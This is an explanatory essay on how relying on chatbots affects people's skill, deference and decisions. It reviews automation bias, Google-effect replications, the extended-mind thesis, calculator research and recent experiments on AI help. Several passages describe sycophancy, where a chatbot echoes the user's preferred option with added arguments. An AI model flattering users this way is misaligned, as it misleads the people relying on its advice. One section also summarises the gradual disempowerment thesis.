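# Cognitive offloading to large language models: effects on skill, deference and leaders' decisions

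## What it means to hand thinking to a chatbot

Cognitive offloading means using something outside the head, such as a note, a calculator or a chatbot, to reduce the mental work a task requires. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots like OpenAI's ChatGPT, have greatly expanded this practice because they take on almost any task a person can put into words, including judging a plan or choosing between options. Critics worry that people who rely on chatbots will get worse at solving problems on their own, that the chatbots' confident tone makes people defer to them more than they should, and that their tendency to agree can distort leaders' decisions.

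The habit is widespread. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 1.2 billion as of December 2026. That figure counts users without distinguishing those who wanted a soup recipe from those who wanted a verdict on a merger.

Suppose a manager at a German firm that sells dishwashers to restaurants asks a chatbot whether to open a branch in Poland. She pastes in last year's sales figures and mentions that Poland looks to her like the obvious next step. Half a minute later she has two pages, with an estimate of the market, a table of competitors, a paragraph on risks and a recommendation to go ahead.

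If she takes the table of competitors and then argues the case through with her sales director, she has offloaded a step and kept the decision. If she lets the recommendation settle the matter, she has delegated the decision, because the system has made the choice as well as supplied information for it. Suppose she has a doubt, because a Polish distributor told her last month that restaurants there mostly lease their machines. If she drops the doubt because the reply reads like the work of an expensive consultant, she has deferred to the system as an authority. Her remark about the obvious next step may also have shaped the reply. If she had written that Poland looked risky, the system might have recommended the opposite, in which case the reply mostly repeated her own opinion with arguments added. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user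 at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

All of this can happen in one afternoon, but the risks differ. Offloading the market estimate may weaken the manager's skill at sizing markets without harming the decision about Poland, if the estimate is right. Delegation and deference put that decision at risk whenever the reply is wrong. Agreement can spoil it even if she checks every figure, because the figures come from a case built for the side she already favoured. So an experiment in which students lose skill at algebra is little evidence of whether a chatbot's flattery can lead a chief executive to make a bad acquisition.

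*Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) gives the standard definition of offloading, which is physical action that changes the information processing a task requires, so as to reduce cognitive demand. Its examples are tilting your head to look at a rotated picture and setting a phone reminder for an appointment. Typing a question to a chatbot also fits the definition, though it is very different from tilting your head. According to the paper's key points, reproduced in Neuroscience News' *Using the Outside World to Save on Brainpower*, people offload partly based on how good they think they are at the task, and they can be wrong about that. A manager who wrongly believes she is bad with numbers may hand over sums she could have done.

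OpenAI treats delegation as a selling point. People come to ChatGPT "to decide what to do next", the company writes in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*. It argues that advertising has real value when people are close to a decision, as long as the options carry clear labels. Mediasat describes OpenAI's newer agents, which the company calls dots, as always on and able to act without a prompt. A dot can spot a change in a connected calendar or mailbox that the user may have missed, and can pay for a purchase once the user confirms it. Users of such an agent therefore delegate some of the work of noticing what needs attention, as well as some of their choices.

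### Too much reliance, and too little

Psychologists worried about this in aircraft cockpits decades before chatbots. Mosier and Skitka (1996) defined automation bias as a mental shortcut in which people accept a machine's output instead of checking carefully for themselves. It can lead a pilot to miss a problem because no alarm went off, which is an error of omission, or to do what the system indicates even though it is wrong, which is an error of commission. The dishwasher manager would make an error of omission if she failed to look into Polish leasing because the reply never mentioned it, and an error of commission if she budgeted from the reply's market estimate when her own invoices contradicted it.

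Older research suggests that experience offers little protection against automation bias. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found the bias in novices and experts, in individuals and teams, and concluded that training or instructions cannot prevent it. That is a strong conclusion, and the research behind it predates chatbots. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) applies the term to AI and defines it slightly differently, as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system, which can lead people to favour its output despite contradictory information.

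Overreliance, as used here, means following advice when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting advice that is right. Someone who stops checking a machine that happens to be right is therefore not overrelying on it, but does show automation bias in Mosier and Skitka's sense. This case is common and does no immediate harm. Shaw and Nave's more recent term "cognitive surrender", for adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny, is closer to automation bias, since it describes what the person does whether or not the answer is correct.

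Authority bias means giving a claim more weight because its source seems authoritative, whatever the evidence for it. Unlike a person with automation bias, who doesn't check, a person with authority bias may check, find the distributor's warning about leasing, and still side with the chatbot. Calibration would help here, meaning a match between how confident someone sounds or feels and how often they are right.

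A study that measures only overreliance can mislead badly because it misses underreliance, where people ignore correct answers from the chatbot. If a chatbot is right on 80 of 100 questions, someone who accepts every answer scores 80 and overrelies 20 times. Someone who ignores the chatbot and scores 60 never overrelies, but does worse. The chatbot made only 20 mistakes, so it was right on at least 20 of the 40 questions she got wrong.

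### How a chatbot differs from a calculator

People raised similar concerns about calculators and search engines, and Plato has Socrates worry about writing. A reader may fairly ask why chatbots should be different.

A calculator does the arithmetic, but its user decides which sum to do and what the result means, so she knows exactly which part of the work she has given away. A chatbot can also choose the sum, interpret the result and draft the email announcing it, and nothing in the tool marks the point at which she should take over again. A classic search engine returns a list of pages, so the user has to open a few, notice who wrote them and deal with their disagreements. A chatbot typically returns one finished answer with reasons. The reasons give the reader something to check, but they also make the answer feel as though somebody has already checked it.

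A chatbot can give a wrong market estimate in the same fluent prose as a right one, which makes the error harder to notice than a dead calculator battery that leaves the screen blank. Unlike a calculator or a printed reference book, a chatbot can also change its answer according to what the user seems to hope for.

The line between chatbot and search engine is blurring. OpenAI says that ChatGPT now handles about one search-like query for every five that Google handles, and that people increasingly bring it finance and health questions (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*). The ratio is uncertain because OpenAI hasn't explained how it made the comparison, and an outside firm, Ahrefs, put the figure at about 12 percent using mid-2025 data.

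### The search-engine precedent

Google was the last technology to set off this argument, and the research on it ran into problems. Sparrow, Liu and Wegner published four experiments in *Science* in 2011. In the most memorable result, students recalled fewer trivia facts, such as that an ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain, when they believed the computer had saved them, and were better at recalling where to find them. This became known as the "Google effect", although nobody in the experiments used Google. The British Psychological Society pointed out that writing the facts in a notebook or telling them to a friend might have had the same result.

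In the first of the four experiments, students answered easy or hard trivia questions and then named the colour in which words appeared on a screen. People are slower at this exercise, called a Stroop task, when a word's meaning grabs their attention. After hard questions, the students were slower on words like "Google", and the authors concluded that not knowing an answer makes people think of the internet.

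That claim has not held up. In 2018 Camerer and colleagues published repeats of 21 social science experiments from *Science* and *Nature*, including this one, for which they found no significant effect. FORRT's *Google Effects on Memory*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, gives a p-value of 0.26 for the first round of data and 0.45 for both rounds pooled, where researchers usually want less than 0.05. But the repeat was not quite conclusive, as McGill University's *Digital amnesia has been exaggerated* explains, because the team could not reach Sparrow's group to get the full protocol. Sparrow objected afterwards that the repeat showed the same words too many times, made the accompanying memory task too easy and used outdated computer terms from 2006.

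To address those complaints, experimenters at a psychology college in Berlin repeated the test with new words, showed each one only once and made people hold a fresh six-digit number in mind on every trial. *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"* (2020) reports that the data from 89 participants were five times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one. The team had tested 117 people but departed from its registered plan by dropping the older ones after seeing the age range. With everyone included, the ratio rose to nine to one against the effect. The team also found problems in the original study. It is unclear whether 46 or 69 students took part, and one headline comparison rested on four words picked from a longer list without explanation.

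The memory result has held up better, but it depends on people expecting to be able to retrieve what they saved. Researchers at a 2018 conference reported repeated failures to reproduce it, according to The Hechinger Report, a US education news outlet. (The outlet also counts the Camerer project as evidence against the Google effect in general, but that project retested only the colour-naming experiment.) In 2021, a group at the University of California, Santa Cruz reproduced the memory effect by adding a practice round in which participants saw that their saved files would be there when they needed them. The effect disappeared when the practice round showed that saving was unreliable.

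Another 2021 paper, *Information without knowledge*, tested how much people learn when they actually search for information. According to The Hechinger Report, across five experiments, people who had to find a page through Google learned less from it than people who were given the same text or a direct link. Yet the searchers were just as confident that they had mastered the material, and sometimes more so. This mismatch between learning and confidence is the finding most worth applying to chatbots.

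Offloading can also help memory. In three other experiments, people who saved one file before studying a second remembered the second better, as long as they trusted that the first had been saved. People with more prior knowledge also seem less susceptible to the effects of offloading, as Gong and Yang (2024) report in *Google effects on memory*, a meta-analysis of this literature. These studies tested memory for facts, so they can't show whether offloading affects reasoning in the same way.

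### Scores with the chatbot and without it

Much of the confusion about chatbots and skill comes from mixing up assisted performance, which is how well a person does a task with a chatbot, and unaided performance, which is how well the person does afterwards without it. In an invented example with scores out of 100, one group practises with a chatbot and the other without, and then everybody sits a test alone.

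| Group | Score during practice | Score on the test, no chatbot for anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Practised with a chatbot | 85 | 55 |
| Practised without one | 65 | 65 |

A software company that advertises a 20-point gain in scores and a teacher who worries about a 10-point loss could both be right. Which number matters depends on whether the person will have the chatbot when doing the work. An accountant who always works with the software may care mainly about the score of 85 with it. The score of 55 without it matters if the system goes down, or if her job is to catch the software's mistakes.

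Even the chatbot group's score of 55 is ambiguous, because the table doesn't show where the groups started. If both would have scored 50 before practice, the chatbot group improved by 5 points and the other group by 15, so the chatbot group learned less but didn't get worse. If both would have scored 65, the chatbot group dropped 10 points, which is deskilling, the loss of a skill a person already had. Anyone claiming that chatbots make people worse at something therefore needs a measurement from before people used them.

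The mechanism psychologists usually propose explains failing to acquire a skill better than it explains losing one. Storm, a memory researcher, told UC Santa Cruz's news service that people who get used to Google retrieve things from their own memory less often, and so miss the chance to build deeper structures of knowledge. For a student, this means never acquiring the skill. An experienced doctor or programmer has already built those structures, and how fast they decay without practice is a separate question with its own evidence.

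How a study sorted people into groups also matters. Suppose a survey finds that heavy chatbot users score lower on a reasoning test. Using the chatbot may have weakened their reasoning. Or people who find reasoning hard may use chatbots more, which is quite plausible given Risko and Gilbert's point that people offload according to how they rate their own abilities. Overwork could produce the same pattern, by making people both rely on the chatbot and do badly on the test. We can't distinguish between these explanations from a correlation alone. In a randomised experiment, chance determines who gets the chatbot, so the groups should be alike on average beforehand, and a sizeable difference afterwards is probably due to the chatbot.

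Experiments are usually less realistic than everyday chatbot use. Experimenters can take a chatbot away from volunteers after an hour of practice problems, but they can't easily assign a thousand managers to work with or without one for ten years. Claims about slow effects over a career therefore have to rest on weaker evidence.

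## Three views of what reliance does to thinking

Nobody has run a ten-year experiment on chatbot use, so people who argue about its effects on thinking rely heavily on older ideas about how minds work. Some think that relying on a chatbot erodes thinking, because skill comes from effort and the chatbot removes the effort. Others reply that people have always thought with the help of tools and other people, and that a chatbot is a new form of that help. Still others think the effect depends on what a person asks the chatbot to do. Few researchers hold only one of these views, and some of the best objections to each come from its own supporters.

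### Reliance erodes thinking

A teacher can see how well a pupil performs during a lesson, but she has to infer what the pupil learned from what the pupil still knows a week or a month later. Bjork and Bjork (2011) base their advice on this distinction in *Making Things Hard on Yourself, But in a Good Way*. They argue that conditions under which people improve quickly often produce little lasting learning, while conditions that slow them down often produce knowledge that lasts and carries over to new problems. They call the helpful obstacles "desirable difficulties". Examples include spreading study over several days, mixing topics instead of finishing each in turn, and answering questions from memory instead of rereading the chapter.

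To explain why this works, they propose that every memory has two strengths. Storage strength is how well the memory connects with other things the person knows. Retrieval strength is how easily it comes to mind now, and it alone determines current performance. The higher the retrieval strength already is, the less further practice adds to storage strength. Repeating a phone number you read a second ago therefore adds almost nothing to storage strength, while recalling it an hour later adds a good deal.

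Long before chatbots, the Bjorks wrote that when you look up an answer you could have produced yourself, "you rob yourself of a powerful learning opportunity". Their point also applies to chatbots, which extend looking things up to nearly any mental task, including many with no answer in a textbook. People also tend to mistake good performance for learning. A student who solves a dozen fraction problems with a chatbot's help may well conclude that she has mastered fractions.

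Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, worry that relying on AI makes people less willing to make an effort. They contrast chatbots with a good mentor, who notices when a student keeps coming back for solutions and talks to the student about practice. Current chatbots almost never do this. In the team's experiments, people who lost a chatbot partway through a task tended to give up more often than people who never had one. The paper proposes two mechanisms that may explain this, but the experiments did not test either one directly.

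The first mechanism is a change in how long people think a task should take. If a chatbot routinely finishes a job in seconds, people come to expect that speed, and doing the job unaided starts to feel like a slog. Liu and colleagues compare this to the way people get used to a higher income and stop noticing it. They also argue that each task a person hands over shifts the expectation further and makes handing over the next one more tempting.

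An example with invented numbers shows how the loop would run. Suppose an analyst's problems each take ten minutes unaided and almost no time with a chatbot, and she judges how long a problem should take by the average of her recent ones. If she hands over two in every ten, that average is eight minutes, so the next problem she does herself feels two minutes too long. This makes her inclined to hand over more. At five in ten the average is five minutes, and at nine in ten it is one minute, so the same ten-minute problem feels nine minutes too long even though it is no harder than before.

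The loop doesn't have to run that far. If two minutes of extra annoyance don't change what she does, she can stay at two in ten for the rest of her career. How far it runs depends on how strongly people react to the annoyance, which Liu and colleagues don't estimate.

Their other mechanism is about self-knowledge. People learn what they can do by struggling with things and sometimes succeeding. Someone who never struggles has little basis for judging whether another five minutes would solve the problem, so she may quit when she is close to an answer. If people decide what to offload based on how they rate their own abilities, as Risko and Gilbert argue, those decisions will get worse too.

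Liu and colleagues argue that a child who can't handle fractions can't get to algebra, whatever machines can do. This is their answer to the anticipated objection that fractions are just the kind of work machines should do. A skill that an adult doesn't use in daily life may still have helped her learn one that she needs.

### From lost practice to lost influence

The broadest version of the worry concerns whole societies. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, start from the claim that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well at present. They attribute this partly to voting and consumer choice, but suspect the larger reason is that these systems cannot run without human work and thought. For example, a government that needs taxpayers, soldiers and an educated workforce has reasons to keep its citizens healthy and give them a say.

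If AI can do the same work better or more cheaply, those reasons weaken. Nobody has to plan this. A company that insists on human judgement loses business to one that doesn't, and the winners can spend their profits on persuading politicians and the public to remove protections for human jobs. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could end with people unable to command resources or influence events, which they would count as an existential catastrophe even if no AI system ever seized power.

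Individual skill can decline through what they call anticipatory disinvestment. Expecting AI to take over a task can help bring that about, because people then have less reason to learn the task and employers have less reason to teach it. Suppose the dishwasher company stops training junior staff to size up foreign markets because it expects a chatbot to do this well enough soon. Five years later nobody at the company can do it, so the chatbot gets the job even if it never became very good.

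Liu and colleagues present their experiments as cognitive evidence for gradual disempowerment, but sessions of about fifteen minutes are weak support for such a broad claim. They also get the relation between the two arguments slightly wrong, because Kulveit's scenario can occur even if people stay as capable as they are now and AI overtakes them. Widespread loss of skill would speed the process up and make it harder to reverse, but proof of such a loss would leave the main claims about firms and governments untested. *Why do we need social singularity? (2026)*, a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they also assume, explicitly or implicitly, that AI progress will continue without interruption.

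The Bjorks' theory of memory is a good objection to the whole erosion view. Bjork and Bjork (2020), in *Desirable Difficulties in Theory and Practice*, say that psychologists had "completely discredited" the intuitive idea that memories decay with disuse. Their theory holds that people instead lose access to memories, and that the better they once learned something, the more slowly they lose access and the faster they regain it. An accountant who did her own reconciliations for fifteen years before software took over may therefore be rusty, but a little practice should bring most of her skill back. The theory implies a much worse outcome for a trainee who started with the software, because he has no stored skill to recover.

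The Bjorks also stress that only some difficulties are desirable. Many teach nothing, including problems the learner knows too little to make progress on. A student who has stared at an equation for an hour without knowing what the symbols mean isn't building storage strength, so she loses nothing if a chatbot explains them. The argument from effort is therefore an objection only to help with things the person could have managed without it.

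### Delegation is how humans think

The complaint about lost practice is some 2,400 years old. In Plato's *Phaedrus* (trans. Harold North Fowler, 1914), Socrates tells of an inventor, Theuth, who presents writing to the Egyptian king Thamus and promises that it will improve people's memories. Thamus replies that it will make them forgetful, because they will trust marks outside themselves and stop exercising their own memory. He adds that readers will seem to know a great deal but mostly know very little.

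People who are relaxed about chatbots like this story, and their point holds even if Thamus was right that writing would weaken memory. Writing may have ruined the memories of people who could once recite epics, but hardly anyone would give it up to get that ability back. The story shows that a skill can decline without leaving people worse off overall, though it doesn't show that the same will be true of the next tool.

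In *The Extended Mind*, the philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue that a tool can be part of its user's mind. One of their examples is Tetris, the computer game in which a player fits falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape 90 degrees in your head takes about a second, while pressing a button to turn it on screen takes about 0.3 seconds, so players press the button partly to find out whether the shape will fit. Now suppose that a player has a brain implant that turns shapes as fast as the computer. We would readily call what the implant does part of her thinking, and the only difference with the button is that the work happens outside her head. Clark and Chalmers conclude that if we would count a process as thinking when it happens in the head, we should also count it when it happens outside.

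Clark and Chalmers extend this to beliefs with the story of Inga and Otto, who both want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything down, so he looks up the address in his notebook. Most of us would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. They argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so he also believed it before he looked it up.

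If the chatbot is part of how someone thinks, then testing her skill without it is like taking away Otto's notebook and concluding that he has a poor memory. Clark and Chalmers accept that performance falls when the tool is gone, just as it would if a surgeon removed part of the brain. To the objection that real thinking must be portable, they reply that brains also fail temporarily, in sleep or after too much drink, and that what matters is whether a resource is generally there when its owner needs it.

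That answer covers only part of what critics measure. In the invented scores from earlier, the chatbot group fell from 85 with the chatbot to 55 without it, and the extended-mind argument explains this drop well. Critics object to the other gap, the ten points between that 55 and the 65 scored by people who had practised alone. To dismiss it, a defender of delegation has to argue that the ten points don't matter because the person will nearly always have the chatbot.

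A more everyday argument for delegation is that people rely on experts all the time and would be foolish not to. The dishwasher manager doesn't redo her tax adviser's calculations, and would probably make them worse if she did. Clark and Chalmers allow that an accountant or secretary might hold some of a person's beliefs, given enough trust, reliance and easy access. Anyone who accepts a doctor's diagnosis without studying medicine has delegated a judgement that matters far more than a market estimate, and nobody calls that a failure to think. We can partly calculate how accurate a chatbot has to be before the same trust makes sense. But trust in doctors also rests on training, licences and colleagues who can object, and a person who trusts a chatbot needs some substitute for those.

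Clark and Chalmers's own conditions show the trouble with treating a chatbot like Otto's notebook. Otto consults the notebook constantly, can get at it easily and automatically accepts what he reads there. He also consciously accepted each entry in the past, which is why it is in the notebook, though Clark and Chalmers aren't sure that a belief requires this. A chatbot on a phone easily meets the first two conditions. The third, automatic acceptance, is the habit that other researchers call cognitive surrender. The market estimate fails the fourth, because the manager has never seen it before. In 1998 Clark and Chalmers doubted that the internet would qualify as part of anyone's beliefs, unless the person was unusually reliant on computers, good with them and trusting, a description that now fits many people.

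If the chatbot does qualify as part of the user's mind, its reliability matters more. Clark and Chalmers imagine a second Otto who once wrote down 51st Street by mistake as the museum's address. They say that he believes the museum is on 51st Street and will walk there. By the same reasoning, a manager who automatically accepts a chatbot's wrong estimate has a false belief of her own.

The philosopher Brie Gertler separates the claim that a calculator clipped to its owner may be part of how that person processes information from the more contentious claim that beliefs can exist outside the head. The first claim applies more plausibly to a chatbot than the second does. Unlike calculators and notebooks, though, a chatbot supplies new content in the middle of the work. *Generative midtended cognition (2024)* coins the term "midtended" for drawing and writing with such systems, and the risks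 it discusses include creative atrophy and alienation.

Dirk Lindebaum, a professor at the University of Bath, rejects the comparison with older tools more bluntly. In Refractor's *Are Chatbots Eroding Our Thinking Abilities?* he argues that chatbots undermine people's ability to take responsibility for finding, judging and combining information, and turn them into passive consumers of knowledge. Clark regards offloading as neither good nor bad in itself. But he told New Scientist that, at least sometimes, "offloading begets offloading", which is very close to the loop that Liu and colleagues describe. He also worries about what happens to people who depend on online services when those services go down.

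### What happened with calculators

People most often compare language models to calculators, whose effects, unlike those of writing, were tested in experiments. Suydam reviewed the early classroom research and found 43 comparisons in which pupils with calculators scored higher and only five in which pupils without them did. Some of the early studies had doubtful designs. But in 1986 Hembree and Dessart combined Suydam's material with other studies, more than 70 in all, and concluded that using calculators in lessons did not harm pupils' ability to calculate, even when they were tested with pencil and paper. Because those tests measured unaided performance, the result is direct evidence against the fear that reliance erodes skill.

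Suydam's 1979 conclusion applied only to pupils who had learned the basics first. The reassuring findings in these reviews also covered only written arithmetic, and mental arithmetic is a different skill.

Good evidence didn't end the argument about calculators either. The National Council of Teachers of Mathematics, in the US, published Anthony Ralston's "Let's Abolish Pencil-and-Paper Arithmetic". In the same issue, the editor wrote that teachers were still a long way from agreeing about calculators, more than 25 years after they started asking about them.

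The research refutes the general claim that people must lose a skill whenever a machine can do it for them. It is weaker evidence about chatbots, because chatbots can also do the part of the work that a calculator leaves to its user, as Kulveit and colleagues also point out. For example, a pupil can paste a word problem into a chatbot and get an answer without reading the whole problem.

The setting was also different. Teachers could decide when students used calculators, and could wait until the class knew its tables. A fourteen-year-old doing homework at home the night before it is due decides for himself when to use a chatbot. Suydam's condition concerns how people use the tool, and it points towards the remaining view.

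### The manner of use decides

One of the harder problems in Liu and colleagues' paper is (5/6 − 1/4) × (3/5 + 1/10). A student who types "answer?" into a chatbot gets 49/120 without doing any of the arithmetic. Another student asks the same chatbot how to start, and it tells her to find a common denominator inside each bracket. She works out 7/12 and 7/10 herself, then multiplies them to get the same answer.

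On this view, chatbots harm thinking when their help replaces a learner's effort, but teach when it directs that effort. The view combines the Bjorks' claim that struggle helps people learn with Clark's claim that tools do no harm, and applies each to a different way of using a chatbot. Experiments by Liu and colleagues provide some support, since participants who asked for hints did better afterwards than those who asked for answers. But participants chose how to use the chatbot, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

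The Bjorks argue in their 2020 paper that the right level of difficulty depends on what the learner already knows, so a rule of giving hints instead of answers isn't enough. Telling a student about common denominators helps her if she has never heard of them. If she learned about them last week and would have remembered in another minute, the same hint deprives her of practice at remembering. A good human tutor judges which case applies from the pupil's face, her past work and how long she has been stuck. Anyone who wants a chatbot to direct users' effort has to find a way for it to make the same judgement, or get the user to make it.

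The manager could ask the chatbot what she would need to know before opening a branch in Poland, and then find out herself. She would still do most of the thinking, and the reply might remind her to look into leasing. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* similarly argues that an AI reply may lead students to reframe a problem, ask a new question or reconsider an assumption. Barbara Larson, who teaches at Northeastern University, suggests in Refractor that people challenge a chatbot's replies and ask it to explain them and give sources. Mathias Stadler, a professor at LMU Munich, compares chatbots to fast food, which is better than nothing in a pinch but makes a bad diet.

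On this view, it can also be fine to use a chatbot out of laziness. A manager who doesn't want to get better at writing emails loses nothing she values when a chatbot writes them. But the view provides no way to decide which skills are worth the effort of keeping, and a junior employee may not know yet.

The biggest problem with this view is that people may not use chatbots in the way that is good for them. The Bjorks, who have spent decades recommending harder ways to study, admit in the 2020 paper that they once thought, somewhat naively, that showing people the benefits would be enough to persuade them. Harder methods make performance worse at first, and the benefits come later. In one experiment they describe, people learned to recognise the styles of 12 painters. Most learned better when the painters were mixed together, but most believed afterwards that seeing one painter at a time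 had worked better. People who can't tell which method taught them more, even after taking the test, are unlikely to choose the right one when they study.

The choice is harder with a chatbot than with a textbook because the easy option is always one message away. A company can build a tutor that doesn't give answers, but the student can easily open a different chatbot. Liu and colleagues doubt that measures aimed at users, such as tutor-style chatbots or limits on use, can be more than "band-aids" while the temptation to offload is everywhere. They want developers to change the systems' objectives. If their first mechanism is right, the problem also grows with use, because each quick answer makes the next hint feel slower.

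The view also risks becoming impossible to refute, because its supporters can attribute any harm a study finds to bad use of the chatbot and any benefit to good use. To avoid this, they have to define good and bad use in advance, then randomly assign people to each kind of help.

### Where the views part

Most of this disagreement is about six points. Evidence is relevant to all of them, though the third also depends on what people value.

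1. Does unaided skill fall? Anyone who fears erosion expects chatbot users to do worse alone than people who practised without one. A defender of delegation can live with that for whatever the tool has taken over. If the manner of use decides, the fall should show up among people who get answers and mostly disappear among people who get hints.

2. If it falls, how long does the fall last? The analyst's sense of how long a problem should take might recover after a week without a chatbot. The Bjorks' theory suggests that experts would relearn quickly and that novices would have little to relearn. A test taken minutes after the chatbot disappears can't settle this.

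3. Does it matter while the tool stays available? Clark and Chalmers would say that it mostly doesn't, if the tool is reliable enough. But catching the chatbot's mistakes often takes the same skill that people stopped practising.

4. People may or may not defer more to a chatbot when it is right than when it is wrong. The comparison with trusting a doctor depends on this. If a confident tone moves people as much as accuracy does, they are trusting the tone.

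5. Otto's notebook never changes the museum's address to please him. The argument for delegation assumes a source whose answers don't depend on what the user hopes to hear, and a chatbot that agrees too readily breaks that assumption. What nobody can work out from theory is how much this shifts the decisions of people in charge, who often have a favourite option before they ask.

6. Will people choose the harder kind of help when the easy kind is free? If they won't, the manner of use could decide everything and the knowledge would still protect very few people, unless schools, employers or developers made the choice for them.

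## Experiments that take the chatbot away

To find out whether people do worse without a chatbot after using one, researchers can give a chatbot to a random half of a group, take it away and then test everyone. Liu and colleagues did this in three experiments, published in April 2026, with 1,222 people in the United States. Other teams have run similar tests with logic puzzles, programming and essays. People who had help usually did worse afterwards, but the differences are smaller and less certain than they first appear.

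### Fractions with a skip button

For the first experiment, Liu and colleagues recruited 354 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and gave them 15 fraction problems. The early ones were as simple as 3/5 + 1/4, and the later ones took up to three steps. The researchers randomly assigned 191 people to have a sidebar with GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, for the first 12 problems. The model already had each problem and its solution, so it could answer immediately and correctly. The other 163 people worked alone. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems unaided.

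Participants could press a button to skip a problem. They were paid a flat $2.60 with no penalty for wrong answers, so they lost nothing by guessing. Liu and colleagues therefore treat a skip as a decision not to try, separate from ability. This is only partly convincing, because someone who has forgotten how to divide fractions may also skip, and anyone on flat pay earns more per hour by skipping everything.

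On the last three problems, the chatbot group solved 57 percent on average, and the control group solved 74 percent. The chatbot group also skipped more of the problems, 20 percent compared with 11 percent. This looks like a big effect for 13 minutes of work on fractions.

Much of the difference between the groups may come from a flaw in how the team chose whose results to count. To make sure everybody could do basic fractions, they dropped people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. People in the control group had to solve three themselves, but someone in the chatbot group who couldn't add 3/5 and 1/4 could copy three answers from the sidebar and stay in. Together with a simple attention check, the rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the chatbot group. The control group probably lost most of its weakest members, while the chatbot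 group kept its own.

In the worst case, everyone the team removed would have scored zero on the last three problems. Including them would lower the control group's average from 0.74 to 0.54 and the chatbot group's from 0.57 to 0.55, which eliminates the difference. Some of those people would surely have solved something, so the exclusions probably don't explain the whole difference. But we can't tell from the first experiment how big the effect is.

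Liu and colleagues noticed this flaw themselves and repeated the experiment with 667 new participants. Before anyone had a chatbot, all participants did three easy problems alone, and the team excluded those who solved none, so the chatbot couldn't affect who was excluded. The exclusion rates were now almost equal, at 11.7 percent in the chatbot group and 12.9 percent in the control group. The control group also got a sidebar, containing worked solutions that all participants had already seen, and lost it when the chatbot group lost GPT-5.

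In the second experiment, the gap was smaller, at 0.71 against 0.77. With three problems per person, that is about one fewer correct answer for every five or six people. Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, fell from 0.45 in the first experiment to 0.20 in the second, which psychologists usually call small. The 95 percent confidence interval for the second runs from 0.03 to 0.36, so the true effect could be close to nothing or nearly twice the estimate.

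For fractions, 0.20 is the better estimate because the second experiment fixed the flaw and kept almost twice as many people. Weak initial skills don't seem to explain the result either. Among people who solved all three easy problems at the start, the solve rates were 0.78 with the chatbot and 0.85 without.

The evidence that using the chatbot makes people give up is weaker. In the second experiment, the chatbot group skipped 10 percent of the final problems and the control group 7 percent. This difference was not statistically significant: if the chatbot had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in four. For fractions, only the flawed experiment found a significant difference in skipping between the randomly assigned groups. People who used the chatbot mainly to get answers skipped significantly more than the control group, and Liu and colleagues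 suggest that the chatbot may have a real effect on these people that the group average hides.

Some of the gap between the groups may also reflect memory of particular sums rather than skill with fractions more broadly. In both experiments, the first test problem was (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, which had already appeared among the practice problems. People in the control group had tried to work out the answer, 11/20, on their own a few minutes earlier, while many in the chatbot group had probably copied it. The second test problem also contained (2/3 + 1/4).

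The remaining experiment tested reading instead of fractions. The 201 participants read pairs of short texts and chose how the author of one would respond to the other. In one pair, an analyst finds that a new bus lane would slow most commuters in its first year, and two economists reply that such studies stop too early. Participants answered one question alone, then five with or without GPT-5, depending on their group, and then three unaided. On those last three, the solve rate was 0.76 in the chatbot group and 0.89 in the control group, and the skip rates were 8 percent and 1 percent. Both differences were significant.

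This is better evidence on persistence than the fractions provide, because the team again used a test taken before anyone had help to decide whose results to count. But the final sample was only 168 people, and only the control group's sidebar gave tips on answering such questions. One tip, to look for options that are mostly right but contain one wrong detail, could have helped that group a little.

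### People who asked for answers

After the second fraction experiment, Liu and colleagues asked people in the chatbot group how they had used the chatbot. Most had mainly asked it for answers, and these people did worst on the final problems.

| Group | People | Solve rate | Skip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked mainly for answers | 189 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| Asked for hints or clarification | 82 | 0.76 | 0.05 |
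| Had the chatbot but reported not using it | 37 | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| Control group, no chatbot | 277 | 0.77 | 0.07 |

People were randomly assigned to have a chatbot or not, but those who had one chose how to use it, so we can't conclude from the table that asking for answers does the damage and asking for hints prevents it. The 37 people in the third row did the practice problems without help, just like the control group, yet they scored 12 points higher. An unused chatbot on the screen is unlikely to have made them better at fractions. More likely, people who are good at fractions saw no need for help. If so, the people who asked for answers were probably weaker or less interested from the start, and would have scored below average without any chatbot.

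Liu and colleagues point out that the groups did not differ significantly on the three problems at the start. But three easy problems are a crude measure. Someone who can work out 1/2 ÷ 1/4 may not manage a sum with two brackets, and the problems reveal little about how much effort a person is willing to make. The people who asked for answers also scored 11 points lower on the final problems than on the starting ones, but two of the three final problems were harder than anything in the starting test, so the drop doesn't show that they lost a skill. Liu and colleagues say the comparison is not necessarily causal.

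The hint group scored 0.76, almost the same as the control group's 0.77. If we take the comparison at face value, hints did no harm but taught people nothing extra.

### Making help cheaper

One way around this problem is to vary how tempting the help is and assign people to each version at random. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) did this with logic puzzles in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*. Players used five clues to put six objects in order. They solved puzzles alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without help, then alone again for about eight minutes.

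Players who clicked a button labelled "Get AI help" saw the correct position of one object, chosen at random. This help didn't come from a language model, and players couldn't request explanations or hints. That makes the experiment less like using a chatbot, but better controlled, because every request gave the same amount of correct information.

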